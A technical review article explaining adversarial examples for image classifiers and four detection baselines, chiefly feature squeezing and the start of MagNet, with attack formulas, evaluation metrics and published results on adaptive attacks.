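# Feature squeezing, MagNet, PixelDefend and subset scanning: four published baselines for detecting adversarial examples

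## Adversarial examples, attackers and how detection is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly classified a photograph of a panda. After the researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph, the network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

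Many defences followed, including some designed to detect altered inputs. Four of these detection methods, published between 2017 and 2020, became baselines for later papers. Feature squeezing compares a network's predictions on an image and on a simplified copy. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, to reject strange images and repair the rest. PixelDefend scores and cleans images with a generative model, which estimates how likely an image is. Subset scanning searches a network's activations, the numbers its nodes output, for unusual groups. All four leave the target classifier, the network they protect, unchanged.

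### What counts as an adversarial example

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from an image x that the classifier g labels correctly. A targeted attacker wants an altered image x′ that the classifier puts in one particular class t:

$$g(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

An untargeted attacker is content with any wrong class:

$$g(x') \ne g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

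Here Δ measures how far x′ lies from x, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A person should still see a panda after the change, but nobody can compute that, so researchers limit the distance instead and hope it tracks human perception.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) defines adversarial examples without a perturbation budget. An image is adversarial under this definition if the classifier disagrees with human judgement about it and the image does not occur naturally. The second condition excludes the ordinary errors that every classifier makes on natural images.

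Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image can affect a classifier's output. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Others have proposed different causes, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues still treated the question as open in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

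### Norms, pixel scales and datasets

The distance Δ is usually a norm. For example, suppose an image has four grey pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One attacker adds 0.1 to all four pixels, and another adds 0.4 to only one.

| Norm | What it measures | 0.1 on all four pixels | 0.4 on one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels altered | 4 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
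| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An L∞ budget of 0.2 allows only the first attack, and an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the second. A claim of robustness "at ε = 0.2" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. Real attacks differ in the same way. In Xu and colleagues' tests on small colour photographs, one L∞ attack changed 99% of the pixels by at most 0.008, while one L0 attack changed about 2% of the pixels by up to 0.65.

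The numerical value of a budget also depends on the pixel scale. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Some papers keep those numbers and others divide them by 255, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second, and a budget of 16 is about 0.063. The budget of 0.3 that many papers allow on handwritten digits is about 77 of the 255 steps, which is a clearly visible change. L1 and L2 distances convert by the same factor, but L0 doesn't change because it only counts pixels. Some networks also rescale their inputs internally. The panda attack used an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's own conversion. On the 0-to-1 scale, that step is about 0.004.

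Four collections of labelled images recur in the tests:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- Fashion-MNIST keeps that format and replaces the digits with ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes.
- ImageNet, in the version that Xu and colleagues used, has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes.

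MNIST is an unusual test set because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, its pixels are nearly all ink or no ink. People can therefore read the digits through heavy distortion, and a defender can discard most of the grey levels without losing much. This is less true of photographs. When Xu and colleagues ran an attack that searches for the smallest L∞ change that works, it needed about 0.25 on MNIST, compared with about 0.012 on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on those in ImageNet.

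### The standard attacks

Nearly every attack in this literature relies on the gradient of the loss, the score that measures the classifier's error during training. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how strongly a small change would affect it. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image.

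The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

J is the loss and y is the correct label, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, one of the tested networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the gradient after each step and clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget ε. They changed pixels by 1 per step on the 0-to-255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for a budget of 8.

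*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is BIM started from a random point within the budget. Runs from many such points ended at similar peaks of the loss. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Madry and colleagues argued from this that PGD is the strongest attack that uses gradients alone.

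DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that will make the classifier mislabel it. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, moves the image to the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. The resulting images lie just past a boundary. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that the classifier's mean confidence was 73% on these images, compared with 92% on legitimate ones.

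The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) works under the L0 norm. It calculates how each pixel affects the scores of the target class and all the other classes, changes the pair of pixels that most favors the target class over the others, and repeats. Wiyatno and colleagues report that altering about 4% of the pixels was enough to fool an MNIST classifier.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks are slower and stronger. In the L2 version, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the image that minimises

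$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second uses the logits Z, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and falls as the logit of the target class t rises relative to the highest logit among the other classes. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Two related attacks measure the change with L0 and L∞ instead.

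The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must lead its nearest rival's before the second term stops rewarding a larger lead. Suppose the target has a logit of 7 and its nearest rival 5. With κ = 0, the second term reached its minimum as soon as the target took the lead, so widening the lead doesn't reduce it further. With κ = 40, the search keeps widening the lead until it reaches 40, which requires a larger and more visible change to the image. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that at κ = 0 the image generally lands close to the boundary between classes, where a slight further disturbance may undo the attack. Two detectors tested on "the CW attack" may therefore have faced quite different images, so it is worth checking which κ each test used.

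Attacks differ widely in speed and success rate. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds per image for FGSM, which succeeded 46% of the time. The L∞ version of CW took about 50 seconds per image and succeeded every time. Evaluations still include FGSM, even where it poses little threat, partly because it is so fast.

### Rejecting, repairing and resisting

A defender who suspects an input can reject it, by raising an alarm or refusing to label it, or try to repair it by changing the image so that the classifier labels it correctly. A defender can also build a classifier that labels altered images correctly without repair, usually through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

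Feature squeezing rejects the inputs it detects as adversarial. The classifier often labels the simplified copies of an image correctly, but Xu and colleagues advise against relying on a single simplifying operation as a defence, since an attacker could exploit it. MagNet's detectors reject images that look far from normal, and its reformer, another autoencoder, repairs the rest. PixelDefend can flag images to which its generative model assigns low probability, and it can also purify images before classification. Subset scanning only flags suspicious inputs. None of the four makes the classifier itself robust, though a defender can combine them with adversarial training, as Xu and colleagues did with feature squeezing.

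MagNet's headline figures are easy to misread because it both rejects and repairs images. Meng and Chen count MagNet as correct on an adversarial example if it either flags the image or labels it correctly. If the detectors flag 60 of 100 adversarial images and the classifier labels 30 of the other 40 correctly, MagNet's "accuracy" is 90%, while its detection rate is 60%.

### What the attacker knows

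A static attack targets the classifier as though it had no defence, while an adaptive attack takes the defence into account. To beat a detector, an adaptive attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. One way to search for such an image is to add the detector's score to the quantity that a CW attack minimises. Xu and colleagues say that fooling both the classifier and the detector is much harder than fooling the classifier alone. A real attacker who had read the paper would try to fool both, so a good result against static attacks can overstate how well a detector would work in practice.

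The words "whitebox" and "blackbox" have two meanings here. In the usual sense, given by Wiyatno and colleagues, a whitebox attacker has complete access to the target model and a blackbox attacker sees only its outputs. Meng and Chen use the words for how much the attacker knows about the defence, MagNet. They assume throughout that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Their blackbox attacker does not know MagNet's parameters, their graybox attacker knows its structure and training data but not its parameters, and their whitebox attacker knows all three.

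In MagNet's "blackbox" tests, the attacker computes exact gradients through the classifier but ignores the defence. The term ordinarily means that the attacker can't see inside the classifier. Xu and colleagues assume much the same attacker in their main tests, one who knows the classifier fully but doesn't know about the squeezing, yet they call the attack techniques white-box. Both sets of tests are static, meaning that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

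### Counting detections

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates. For example, suppose a tester has 1,000 legitimate images and 100 attacked ones, 80 of which fooled the classifier.

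| Threshold | Legitimate images flagged (of 1,000) | Successful adversarial examples flagged (of 80) | Failed adversarial examples flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 68 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 76 | 9 |

At a threshold of 1.0, the false positive rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is 68 in 80, or 85%, if only successful attacks count, and 72 in 100, or 72%, if all attacks count. Both figures are legitimate, and papers differ on which they report. Xu and colleagues normally report the rate on successful examples. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods generate "adversarial", though they note that none of the methods guarantees a misclassification. The choice can change the detection rate a great deal for an attack like FGSM on MNIST, which failed more than half the time in Xu and colleagues' tests.

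The choice of threshold determines how many false alarms a detector raises. Xu and colleagues choose a threshold that at most 5% of legitimate training images exceed. On MNIST, Meng and Chen allow each detector a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. Because most inputs are harmless, even a 5% rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If 100 images in every 100,000 are successful attacks, the detector above, at a threshold of 1.0, catches 85 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms.

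To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate image, if ties count as half. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines, and leaving out the failed attacks, gives an AUC of about 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the same detector misses 40% of successful attacks, so an AUC is a poor substitute for a detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

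## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions on an image and a simplified copy

Feature squeezing is probably the simplest of the four methods to build. An 8-bit greyscale image allows 256 shades per pixel, but people can read handwritten digits just as well in pure black and white. The extra shades barely help the classifier and give an attacker more ways to alter the image. Xu and colleagues therefore run the classifier on both the input image and a copy with less detail. If the predictions differ sharply, the detector flags the image.

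In feature squeezing, a squeezer is an operation that removes detail from an image. A useful squeezer has to undo most of an attacker's change while leaving the classifier's predictions on legitimate images nearly the same. The squeezers in the feature squeezing paper are standard image-processing routines, so they need no training.

### Three squeezers

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few evenly spaced levels. To reduce a value x between 0 and 1 to i bits, the squeezer computes

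$$x_{\text{squeezed}} = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left(x \cdot (2^i - 1)\right)}{2^i - 1}$$

At 4 bits, the multiplier is 15 and the levels are about 0.067 apart. A pixel of 0.40 is already on a level, because 0.40 × 15 = 6. If an attacker raises it to 0.43, the product is 6.45, which rounds to 6, so the pixel returns to 0.40. If the attacker raises it to 0.44, the product is 6.6, which rounds to 7, so the pixel becomes 0.467. Rounding has enlarged the change from 0.04 to 0.067. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, warns that a poorly built squeezer can enlarge a perturbation in this way.

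At 1 bit, every pixel becomes black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are already close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 can't push a pixel across the cutoff if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Colour photographs can't be rounded nearly as far. One bit per colour channel leaves eight possible colours out of nearly 17 million, and Xu and colleagues saw a loss of quality below 4 bits.

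Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the window's median value. Suppose a 2 × 2 window on a dark background contains 0, 0, 0.02 and 1, where the 1 is a white dot added by an attacker. Xu and colleagues take the greater of the two middle values, 0 and 0.02, so the dot becomes 0.02. But if the attacker puts two white dots in the same window, the greater middle value is 1 and the dot stays white.

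For each small patch of the image, non-local means finds similar patches within a larger search window and replaces the patch with a weighted average of them. Random noise tends to cancel out in the average, while the pattern that the patches share remains. Xu and colleagues describe each setting with three numbers, so "11-3-4" means an 11 × 11 search window, 3 × 3 patches and a filter strength of 4. They don't use this squeezer on MNIST, because a digit contains too few similar patches.

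### Which squeezer suits which norm

Rounding removes many of the small, widespread changes of an L∞ attack. It keeps the few large changes of an L0 attack, but median smoothing tends to erase them. Xu and colleagues checked this by squeezing adversarial images and counting how many the classifier then labelled correctly.

On MNIST, 1-bit rounding raised the classifier's accuracy on L∞ Carlini-Wagner (CW) images from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on L0 CW images stayed at 0% because the attack had changed some pixels almost completely from black to white. Median smoothing with a 3 × 3 window raised accuracy to 59% to 67% on the L0 images, but only to 43% to 46% on the L∞ images.

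The division is less clear on colour images. On CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median smoothing restored the correct label for 83% to 88% of CW images under all three norms. Non-local means did about as well on the L2 and L∞ versions but restored only 11% on the L0 version. Median smoothing also reduced the classifier's accuracy on legitimate images the most, from 94.84% to 89.29%, while non-local means reduced it to 91.18%.

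Classifying only the squeezed copy, without comparing predictions, could let an attacker exploit the squeezing itself. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an attacker facing 1-bit rounding sets every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. The picture looks uniformly grey to a person, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white image the attacker chooses. Comparing the two predictions should catch this, because the classifier receives a grey square as the original and, say, a clear digit as the squeezed copy.

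### From two predictions to an alarm

The classifier's prediction g(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The detector's score is the L1 distance between the lists for the original and squeezed images:

$$\text{score} = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \rVert_1$$

The score is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if they have all their probability on different classes. Suppose a three-class classifier gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for an image and (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) for its squeezed copy. The absolute differences are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so the score is 1.6. This exceeds 1.1402, the threshold Xu and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, so the detector flags the image.

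A defender doesn't usually know which attack to expect, so the joint detector applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score:

$$\text{score}_{\text{joint}} = \max\left(\text{score}_1, \text{score}_2, \ldots\right)$$

The detector then flags an adversarial image if even one squeezer undoes the attack, but it also flags a legitimate image if one squeezer damages it. The method needs no training, but each extra squeezer requires another run of the classifier, which makes detection slower.

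Xu and colleagues choose the threshold so that the detector flags at most 5% of legitimate training images, which requires no adversarial examples. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) described an earlier version of the detector in a short note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. That version used the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a mixture of legitimate and adversarial images, and it flagged 20.27% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images. They blamed the classifier, which was only 78.3% accurate and gave unstable predictions even on ordinary images.

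The detection threshold depends on how much squeezing changes the predictions on legitimate images. On MNIST, squeezing hardly changes them, so the joint detector's threshold is only 0.0029. The CIFAR-10 threshold is 1.1402, about 400 times higher. Squeezing an adversarial CIFAR-10 image could lower the model's confidence in the wrong class from 95% to 40% and raise its confidence in another class from 3% to 58%. The predicted label would change, but the score would be only 1.10, so the detector would not flag the image.

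A much lower threshold would break the 5% limit. 2 × 2 median smoothing cuts accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images by about 5.5 percentage points, so it must change the predicted label of at least that share of them. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to leave some of those images unflagged.

### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues took the first 100 images in each dataset that the classifier labelled correctly and ran up to eleven attacks on each. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. They ran JSMA and each of the three CW attacks twice, once targeting the next class in numerical order and once targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because the images it produced were unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because their computer ran out of memory.

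They added an equal number of legitimate images, used half of the combined set to choose the threshold and measured performance on the other half. Each attack's detection rate therefore rests on about 50 images or fewer. These are the results for the best joint detector on each dataset:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit depth | 1-bit | 5-bit | 5-bit |
| Median window | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 |
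| Non-local means | None | 13-3-2 | 11-3-4 |
| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| Successful attacks detected | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| Failed attacks detected | 20.00% | 22.22% | 25.00% |
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| AUC | 99.44% | 95.74% | 94.24% |

The ImageNet detector's false positive rate was well above its 5% target. A stricter limit on false positives also leads to a much lower detection rate. When Xu and colleagues lowered the MNIST false positive rate to 0.40% to match MagNet's, the detection rate fell to 78.75%.

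Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where the best single squeezer detected 90.3% of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing alone detected 83.6%, and the other two squeezers added less than one percentage point.

The rates also differ widely between attacks, which the overall rates don't show. Where the table below gives two figures, the first is for the next class and the second for the least likely class.

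| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM (L∞) | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| CW (L∞) | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| DeepFool (L2) | Not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW (L2) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| CW (L0) | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA (L0) | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | Not tested |

The detector did worst on colour images against the two oldest and fastest L∞ attacks. FGSM takes about 0.02 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and fooled the classifier 85% of the time. The detector missed 79% of the images that fooled the classifier, so roughly two in three FGSM images would have fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The overall detection rate on CIFAR-10 was much higher, at 84.53%, because six of the eleven attacks were versions of CW, and the detector caught nearly all of those.

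Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM are harder to detect because they make larger changes than the newer attacks. That may be true of FGSM, but it doesn't fit their own measurements for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed pixels by at most 0.008, compared with 0.012 for the L∞ CW attack aimed at the next class, and its L2 distance was smaller too. Yet the detector caught 55.0% of the BIM images and 98.1% of the CW images. A more likely reason is that BIM uses all the change it is allowed to raise the classifier's loss, whereas CW looks for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. An attack that only just succeeds is easier to undo. In their 2017 note, Xu and colleagues similarly attributed part of their success against CW to the attack changing images as little as possible.

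These figures are for the joint detector, which later papers don't always use when they test "feature squeezing" as a baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a single 2 × 2 median filter and sets the threshold to give a 20% false positive rate on the training data. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to models that answer questions about images. Its score measures how much the match between the model's answers and the correct answers changes when the image is transformed. A deployed detector couldn't compute that score because it wouldn't have the correct answers.

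### Adaptive attacks on the detector

In their 2017 note, Xu and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future research, adding that adapting to the detector "appears to be non-trivial". He, Wei and colleagues (2017) responded within weeks in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacking each squeezer separately and then the combined detector. They started from the L2 version of the CW attack and used up to 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

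Median smoothing was the easier squeezer to beat. An attack that treated the filter as part of the classifier succeeded every time, and its average change to the image was no larger than against an undefended classifier (an L2 distance of 1.29 compared with 1.38 on MNIST, and 0.205 compared with 0.214 on CIFAR-10).

Rounding is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the squeezer is zero. He and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the classifier without the rounding step and testing the rounded version of each intermediate image. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the smallest change. Every attack again succeeded, but the average L2 distance rose to 3.86 for 1-bit rounding on MNIST and 0.945 for 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10.

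To attack the combined detector, they followed the gradients of two copies of the classifier at once, one given the original image and the other given the smoothed copy. They used the rounded copy only to compute the score and kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the MNIST threshold in an early version of Xu and colleagues' work. They found an adversarial example for every image in both datasets.

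The average L2 distance was 4.76 on MNIST, about the same as turning 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.601, less than the 0.945 from the earlier attack on rounding alone, which suggests that the earlier search hadn't found the smallest possible change. The detector scored the attacked CIFAR-10 images as slightly less suspicious than the legitimate images they started from, with averages of 0.168 and 0.225.

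He and colleagues concluded that the combination was at best marginally stronger than its strongest part.

### The rerun and the randomised squeezer

Xu and colleagues reran the attack with He and colleagues' code before their full paper appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2018. They used their own MNIST classifier and the new threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the old one. The attack took roughly 20 seconds per image, some 60 times longer than an ordinary L2 CW attack. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted, 44% when aimed at the next class and 24% when aimed at the least likely class. Xu and colleagues attributed the drop from He and colleagues' 100% success rate to the lower threshold and the different classifier.

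They didn't repeat the test on CIFAR-10, because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack code. The new threshold wouldn't have helped there, because at 1.1402 it leaves an attacker far more room than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had already stayed under.

Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount. With no limit, an attacker can always force a mistake by replacing the image with something else. The successful untargeted images in the rerun had an average L∞ distance of 0.79, and many looked obviously tampered with. When Xu and colleagues clipped every pixel change to 0.3, the success rates fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for both targeted attacks.

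The objection depends a good deal on which norm is used to measure distortion. He and colleagues used L2, and by that measure the same untargeted adaptive images had an average distance of 2.80. This is less than half the 5.905 that Xu and colleagues recorded for FGSM images with an L∞ distance of about 0.3.

Xu and colleagues then tried to make the squeezer unpredictable by replacing the fixed cutoff of 0.5 in 1-bit rounding with a random one, so that an attacker could no longer know exactly which pixels would turn black. They drew the cutoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They also tested an attacker who prepared for this by attacking the cutoffs 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. Neither test limited how much the attacker could change the image.

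| Attack's aim | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attacker prepares for three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The prepared attacker regained much of the lost success and, when targeting the least likely class, succeeded slightly more often than the original attack had against the fixed cutoff. This required larger changes to the images, with the average L2 distance for untargeted attacks rising from 2.80 to 3.63. Randomness made the attack harder, but the test covered only one simple way of preparing for it.

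### Stronger versions of existing attacks

An attacker may not need to model the detector. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the same classifiers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues but increased the strength of existing attacks. For CW, they raised the confidence parameter κ above the value of 10 used in the original tests, and they did the same with EAD, a variant of CW that also penalises the L1 size of the change.

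A higher κ gives the target class a wider logit lead, which squeezing may not undo. Suppose squeezing reduces the lead by 15. An image with a lead of 10 changes label when squeezed, so its score is high. An image with a lead of 40 still has a lead of 25. The classifier assigns nearly all the probability to the same wrong label before and after squeezing, so the score is close to zero.

Sharma and Chen tested 100 random images from each dataset. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks, which had to cause a misclassification and avoid detection by the joint detector. The distances are averages.

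| Dataset | κ | CW success | CW L∞ distance | EAD success | EAD L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 0.568 | 24% | 0.879 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 0.665 | 80% | 0.921 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 0.754 | 95% | 0.957 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 0.831 | 97% | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.033 | 46% | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.073 | 78% | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 0.130 | 94% | 0.206 |
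| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 0.243 | 100% | 0.317 |

The CIFAR-10 result at κ = 10 is the most damaging, even though that κ is the weakest setting in the table. Xu and colleagues caught every L2 CW image at the same κ, but they ran only targeted attacks. None of Sharma and Chen's targeted CW images got through at that setting either. When they ran the attack untargeted, so that any wrong class counted as success, 32% of the images got through, with an average L∞ distance of 0.033, just above the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

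They also raised the budget of BIM, which they call I-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, every untargeted attack succeeded at an L∞ distance of 0.070, up from the 0.008 in Xu and colleagues' tests. On MNIST, the untargeted attack reached 100% success only at 0.9, which clearly distorted the digits.

Sharma and Chen judged by eye that the EAD images had "minimal visual distortion" on both datasets. The objection to He and colleagues' attack also applies to the MNIST images, whose average L∞ distances are far above 0.3, but it is weaker for the CIFAR-10 images.

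### Why clipping understates an attack

Xu and colleagues were right that an attack without a perturbation limit can't measure robustness within that limit. But clipping its results afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the attack wasn't optimized under the limit.

For example, suppose a linear classifier multiplies the changes to four pixels by the weights 2, 1, 1 and 1, adds the products and gives the wrong label if the total reaches 1.4. An attacker who minimises the L2 distance changes the first pixel most, because it has the largest weight.

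| Attack | Pixel changes | Largest change | Total | Fools the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 change | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Same attack, clipped at 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | No |
| Attack planned for a limit of 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Yes |

Clipping takes 0.1 off the first pixel without adjusting the other three to compensate. An attacker who knew about the limit would have changed those three more. A tester who saw only the clipped attack would wrongly conclude that the classifier was safe at 0.3.

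Clipping probably weakens the adaptive attack on feature squeezing more than it weakens this example. The attack's average L∞ distance was 0.79, so clipping at 0.3 shrinks the largest pixel changes by more than half. The classifier's predictions on the image and its squeezed copy must also stay within 0.0029 of each other, and clipping some of the pixels can easily push the predictions further apart. The 1% success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve within the limit, and the test doesn't show how much higher the rate could be.

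A better test would keep the image within the limit at every step and include the detector in the search. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) did this on ImageNet, with an attack that must fool both a classifier and an interpreter, a program that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction. To get past a smoothing squeezer, the attack adds a penalty when the predictions on the image and its smoothed copy disagree. To get past rounding, it first finds an adversarial version of the rounded image, then searches close to the original for an image with a prediction similar to that version's.

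The paper reports detection rates for attacks tailored to two different interpreters, before and after the attack took squeezing into account:

| Squeezer | First interpreter | Second interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit rounding | 84.1% → 11.7% | 94.0% → 29.4% |
| 3-bit rounding | 89.2% → 35.9% | 88.3% → 13.9% |
| 3 × 3 median smoothing | 98.6% → 16.5% | 99.0% → 3.4% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 74.7% → 51.7% | 75.3% → 29.4% |

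Median smoothing had the highest detection rates against the ordinary attack, but its rates fell the most against the adaptive one. These tests covered each squeezer separately, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against the joint detector, where it would have to evade every squeezer at once. They do show that limiting the size of the change to the image doesn't protect the individual squeezers.

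In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer detectors, but not on feature squeezing. They added each detector's score to the attack and kept every image within an L∞ distance of 8/255 of the original throughout the PGD search. Their own detector caught 38.8% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, even though they had trained it against attacks of this kind.

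## MagNet: rejecting and repairing images with autoencoders

MagNet learns from examples what normal images look like, whereas feature squeezing simplifies every image with the same fixed operations. Meng and Chen, who presented MagNet at the CCS security conference in 2017, start from the common conjecture that normal images lie on a manifold, a surface of low dimension that curves through a space of much higher dimension. For example, a 28 × 28 greyscale image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. Images of handwritten digits occupy only a thin part of it, because a few properties, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes, account for most of the differences between them.

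Meng and Chen expect adversarial examples to lie off this surface, and they give two reasons why a classifier mislabels them. An image may lie far from the surface, like a picture with no digit in it, and the classifier must still name a digit. Or it may lie close to the surface, in a region where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet's detectors reject distant images, and its reformer moves nearby ones back towards the surface before the classifier labels them. The name refers to the way a magnet pulls in nearby iron filings and leaves distant ones where they are.

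Nobody can write down the surface of normal images, so MagNet approximates it with autoencoders. The autoencoders train only on normal images, so the defender doesn't need any adversarial examples.

### Detecting a bad copy

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from it. Training minimises the average squared difference between normal images and their copies. The autoencoder should then copy normal images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so MagNet uses the reconstruction error as a stand-in for the distance from the surface:

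$$E(x) = \lVert x - ae(x) \rVert_p$$

Here ae(x) is the autoencoder's copy of the image x, and p is 1 or 2, for the L1 or L2 norm. The choice matters because the norms can rank errors differently. Suppose one copy is off by 0.02 at each of 100 pixels, and another is off by 0.5 at a single pixel. The first copy has the larger L1 error (2 versus 0.5), but the second has the larger L2 error (0.5 versus 0.2). On MNIST, Meng and Chen use one detector with each norm.

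MagNet sets a detector's threshold by running the detector on 5,000 normal images kept out of training and choosing the lowest value that keeps false alarms within a limit. The limit on MNIST is 0.1%, so at most five of the 5,000 images may exceed the threshold. On CIFAR-10 the limit for this detector is 0.5%, or 25 images.

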